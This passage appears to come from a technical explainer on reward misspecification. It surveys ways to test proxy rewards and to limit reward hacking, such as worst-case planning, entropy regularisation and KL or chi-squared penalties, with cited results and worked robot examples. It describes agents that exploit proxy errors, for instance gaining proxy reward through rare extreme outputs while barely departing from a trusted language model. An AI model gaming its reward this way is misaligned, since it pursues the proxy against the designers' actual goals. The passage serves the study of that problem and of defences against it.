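In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. But the STARC theorems show only that the constants exist for each environment, not that they are small, and distances estimated from samples can be far off. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked five rewards correctly.

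The main obstacle is that testing requires a trusted reward. When none exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards learned by different methods, since agreement is a good sign. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a fault. For example, two methods that both learn value instead of reward would agree closely, but the agent would still stop at the instrumental goal.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

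No test rules out every error, so a designer may also want to limit the harm from the errors that remain. Shortening the horizon and MONA are two ways to do this. Another is pessimism, where the agent considers a set of plausible rewards and chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest.

Whether pessimism helps depends on the set of reward functions considered. Suppose the designer knows only that the reward error is at most ε everywhere. In a task that never ends, the worst case lowers every policy's value by the same ε/(1−γ), so a pessimistic agent chooses exactly as before. Pessimism with a single ε can help if runs end. With ε = 0.12 in the corridor, the worst-case value of bumping the wall forever falls from 1.2 to 0, while the value of walking to the charger falls only from 0.81 to 0.48, so the robot goes to the charger.

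Pessimism is more useful when the designer knows where the proxy is least reliable. If the proxy in the two-hall robot example could be wrong by up to 0.01 in the main hall and up to 1 in the rarely visited annexe, the worst-case rewards are 0.49 and −0.4, so the robot goes to the main hall.

Searching through a set of rewards sounds expensive, but Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is often unnecessary. When the transitions are known, planning for the worst reward is equivalent to ordinary planning with a penalty on the policy, which is a form of regularisation. If the errors for the actions in a state form a vector of length at most α, the penalty is

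α × √(sum of the squared action probabilities)

The penalty is α per step for always taking the same action, but only 0.71α for splitting evenly between two actions. The agent hedges because a fixed amount of error can't fall fully on both actions at once. On a five-by-five grid where both rewards and transitions were uncertain, the penalised calculation took 0.02 seconds, while the direct worst-case calculation took 54.8 seconds and gave the same values.

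The equivalence also explains what familiar penalties protect against. A penalty on KL divergence from a trusted policy acts like a worst-case reward, which is lower by the penalty's weight times the logarithm of the agent's probability of taking the action divided by the trusted policy's. If the agent takes an action ten times as often as the trusted policy does, the reward for that action falls by about 2.3 (ln 10) times the weight. This is reasonable protection if reward errors are larger for unusual actions, but nothing guarantees that the errors are smaller than this reduction.

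### Making the policy change gradually

Under entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where a larger α means more randomness. Xu proves that a reward error of at most ε moves at most a share

ε / [2α(1−γ)]

of the probability in any state from one action to another. At the junction with γ = 0.99, a proxy error of 0.002 per step made an ordinary robot switch roads completely. With α = 1, the same error lowers the probability of going right only from 52.5% to 47.5%, within the bound of 10 percentage points.

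Gradual change also makes some faults easier to find. With entropy regularisation, the robot that can reach its charger through wet cement takes that route about half the time, so the designer soon notices.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes actions with lower estimated value. With m actions per state, this can lose as much as α ln m/(1−γ) in value, even if the reward is correct. To guarantee that an error of 0.01 shifts at most 10% of the probability at γ = 0.99, α must be 5. With two actions, the possible loss is then about 350, while a reward of 1 at every step adds up to only 100. Over a long horizon, providing the worst-case guarantee can therefore lose more value than the error it protects against. A policy that changes smoothly can also still be wrong. The annexe has an estimated value of 60 and the main hall 50, so at α = 1 the robot still goes to the annexe more than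 99.99% of the time.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Language model training often penalises KL divergence from the original model, in the hope that the proxy reward is accurate for responses like the original model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether this penalty works depends on how common extreme reward errors are.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are not extremely rare, the agent can gain a lot of proxy reward while hardly changing its policy. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An agent that raises the probability of errors above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in a thousand gains at least about 10 in average proxy reward, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.01. It behaves like the original model in 99.9% of cases, so its average true reward need not improve.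 With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 50.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and in practice the errors are probably not independent of the true reward. A reward with a fixed upper limit prevents the extreme case.

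KL penalties on actions can also understate how much a policy has changed over long horizons, because one unusual action can change everything that follows. In the example with two halls, switching from the data's policy to the annexe gives a divergence of ln 100 = 4.6 at the first step and none afterwards, an average of less than 0.05 per step over 100 steps, even though the policy's occupancy has changed almost completely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the change in occupancy, using the χ² divergence. This is the average squared occupancy ratio under the trusted policy, minus 1, which is 99 for this switch. They prove that the method can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and in their experiments it gave better true reward than penalties on actions.

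Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this idea with pessimism. They assume that the proxy and true reward have a known correlation ρ in the trusted policy's data, and plan for the worst true reward that fits. The improvement over the trusted policy is then at least

ρG − √(1−ρ²) × √(χ² − G²)

where G is the gain in average proxy reward, and the rewards are measured in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.6 and a gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 if χ² is 1, the smallest possible value. It falls to 0.2 at χ² = 1.25 and to −0.2 at χ² = 2. The penalty falls only on changes in occupancy that don't raise the proxy reward.

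In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, partly because it optimises worst-case return. More tellingly, its returns were also higher on average and varied less when Liu and colleagues changed the correlation between proxy and true reward.

The designer still has to supply ρ, and estimating it requires some true rewards. The guarantee also covers only policies that stay where the trusted policy sometimes goes. Elsewhere the correlation doesn't limit the true reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. For example, if no recorded run entered the annexe, the method provides no way to determine whether it is a trap or the best hall in the building.
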